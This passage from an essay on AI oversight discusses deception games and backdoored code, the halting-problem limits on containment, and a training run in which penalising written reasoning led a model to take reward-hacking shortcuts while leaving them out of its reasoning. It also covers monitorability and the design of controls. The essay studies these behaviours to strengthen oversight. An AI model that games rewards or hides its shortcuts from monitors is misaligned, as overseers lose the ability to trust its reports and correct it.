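The figures for the four games are rough. Engels and colleagues calculated the results for chains from single games, without playing the chains themselves, and assumed that the steps were independent, although a mistake at one level could easily cause another at the next. They also told the models to deceive, and this may not resemble deception that a model learns in training. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because their programs worked more often, not because their flaws were harder to spot.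 In Wargames, the model telling the story decided the result, and it tended to reuse details. In 12% of the transcripts, the person the AI tried to manipulate was a scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma.

Ratings can also mispredict the result of a particular pairing. KataGo, for example, has lost games to an attacker that amateurs can beat. In oversight, an opponent might likewise have a trick that defeats a highly rated overseer, and a modestly rated overseer trained for one job might catch a system with far greater general ability.

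### Guarantees for every program and for some

Testing can only estimate how likely a system is to be safe, and people may want more certainty about one that could do great harm. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) that a general guarantee is impossible. They assume the best case for the overseers, in which someone has stated a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in exact programming terms. Even then, they find an obstacle in the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever.

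Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If such a program existed, called Halts, we could write a second program that runs Halts on itself and does the opposite of what Halts predicts. If Halts predicts that the second program will finish, it runs forever, and if Halts predicts that it will run forever, it stops. Halts is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

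A perfect detector of harmful programs would lead to the same contradiction. For any harmless program P, we can build a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if P finishes, so a detector that was right about every program would reveal whether P finishes. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every P.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence, because it applies just as well to ordinary software. No checker can decide for every possible program whether it would make a lift crash into the roof. Engineers can still build safe lifts because they don't have to judge every possible program. They write one that is simple enough to analyse and add a mechanical brake that works whatever the program does.

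*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that any method for the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, must be wrong or give no answer in infinitely many cases, but that a method can still answer correctly for some programs. A program without loops or other repetition always finishes, for example, and a timer that cuts the power after an hour makes any program stop. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove safe. It would reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. Overseers could also require a system to supply a proof together with its design, so that the more capable system does the hard work of finding the proof and the overseers only have to check it.

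So the theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, but not the kind that engineers use. A language model takes a fixed number of steps to produce each word, so nobody needs to solve the halting problem to know that the word will come. The difficulty with today's AI is more practical, because nobody can yet define "harm" as an exact condition on a model's words and actions, or prove that a network with billions of adjustable numbers will avoid it. The most useful programs may not be among those that people can prove safe.

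### Reading a model's written reasoning

Before answering, many language models write out their reasoning in words people can read, which gives overseers a source of evidence they lacked with Thompson's circuit or KataGo. If a model told to repair a program writes that it will just make the tests pass, the overseer learns about the shortcut before looking at the code.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not used in any product, that put pressure on this reasoning. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task, had accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning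 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

An overseer who relied on the model's reasoning would have drawn the wrong conclusion. At the start, the model mentioned about 89 of every 100 shortcuts it took. If shortcuts increased in line with the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the model mentioned about 80 of them. On that assumption, mentions fell by about a tenth while shortcuts rose by about a quarter. Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

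When a model is penalised for reasoning that mentions a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its written reasoning. The shortcut still earns a high score, so training favours leaving it out. The model doesn't need to intend to hide anything, because training strengthens whatever scores well.

One small run is limited evidence, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so penalising the reasoning probably caused the silence about them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

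Reading a model's reasoning therefore helps, as long as nobody trains the model on what the readers find. At the start of the run, it would have revealed nearly nine in ten shortcuts, but it would have missed the rest even without such training. A model that writes about cheating has very probably considered it, but the absence of such writing is weaker evidence that the model isn't cheating.

How long this will remain true is uncertain. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was better than any current one at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. A model with that skill could in principle produce harmless-looking reasoning for almost anything. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, tracks how well overseers can tell what a system is doing and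 whether it is working as intended, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### What control needs

An overseer needs a sound criterion, a way to check that criterion, timely information and the power to intervene, and none of these can make up for the lack of another. Google's penalty failed as a criterion because it measured talk about shortcuts as well as actual shortcuts. The engineers could discover this only because they had a second measure, the solutions, that did not depend on what the model wrote. Developers have to keep such a check out of training, because a model rewarded for passing it may learn to pass it in the wrong way, and they will then need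 another check.

To prevent harm, overseers must notice a problem, decide what to do and do it before the harm occurs. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, and at that rate the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second. No person could have reacted that quickly, but an automatic block on further orders could have, even if nobody understood Power Peg. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much.

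A limit of this kind works only if someone can say in advance which number must not get too large. That is easy when the limit is on money. It is harder when an AI system writes code or does research, because a harmful action may look much like a useful one. Developers now often use a second language model to review an agent's actions and block the bad ones before they take effect. This is fast enough, but it brings back the problem of a judge that is weaker than the system it judges.

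Control also has to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues point out that the chance of keeping control shrinks with every occasion on which people could lose it for good. If each occasion carries a 1% risk and one arises every month, the chance of keeping control falls to half in less than six years. Overseers can improve these odds by making each check more reliable or by giving a system fewer opportunities to do lasting harm.

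To control a system, overseers need to know when to intervene. Knight's staff could have disconnected the program within minutes, but they spent that time looking for the fault because nobody had told them to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". With such a rule, a junior technician could have stopped the trading without knowing what was wrong. Deciding in advance matters even more when the system can argue, because an overseer who waits may have to judge arguments for carrying on made by a system that reasons better than she does.
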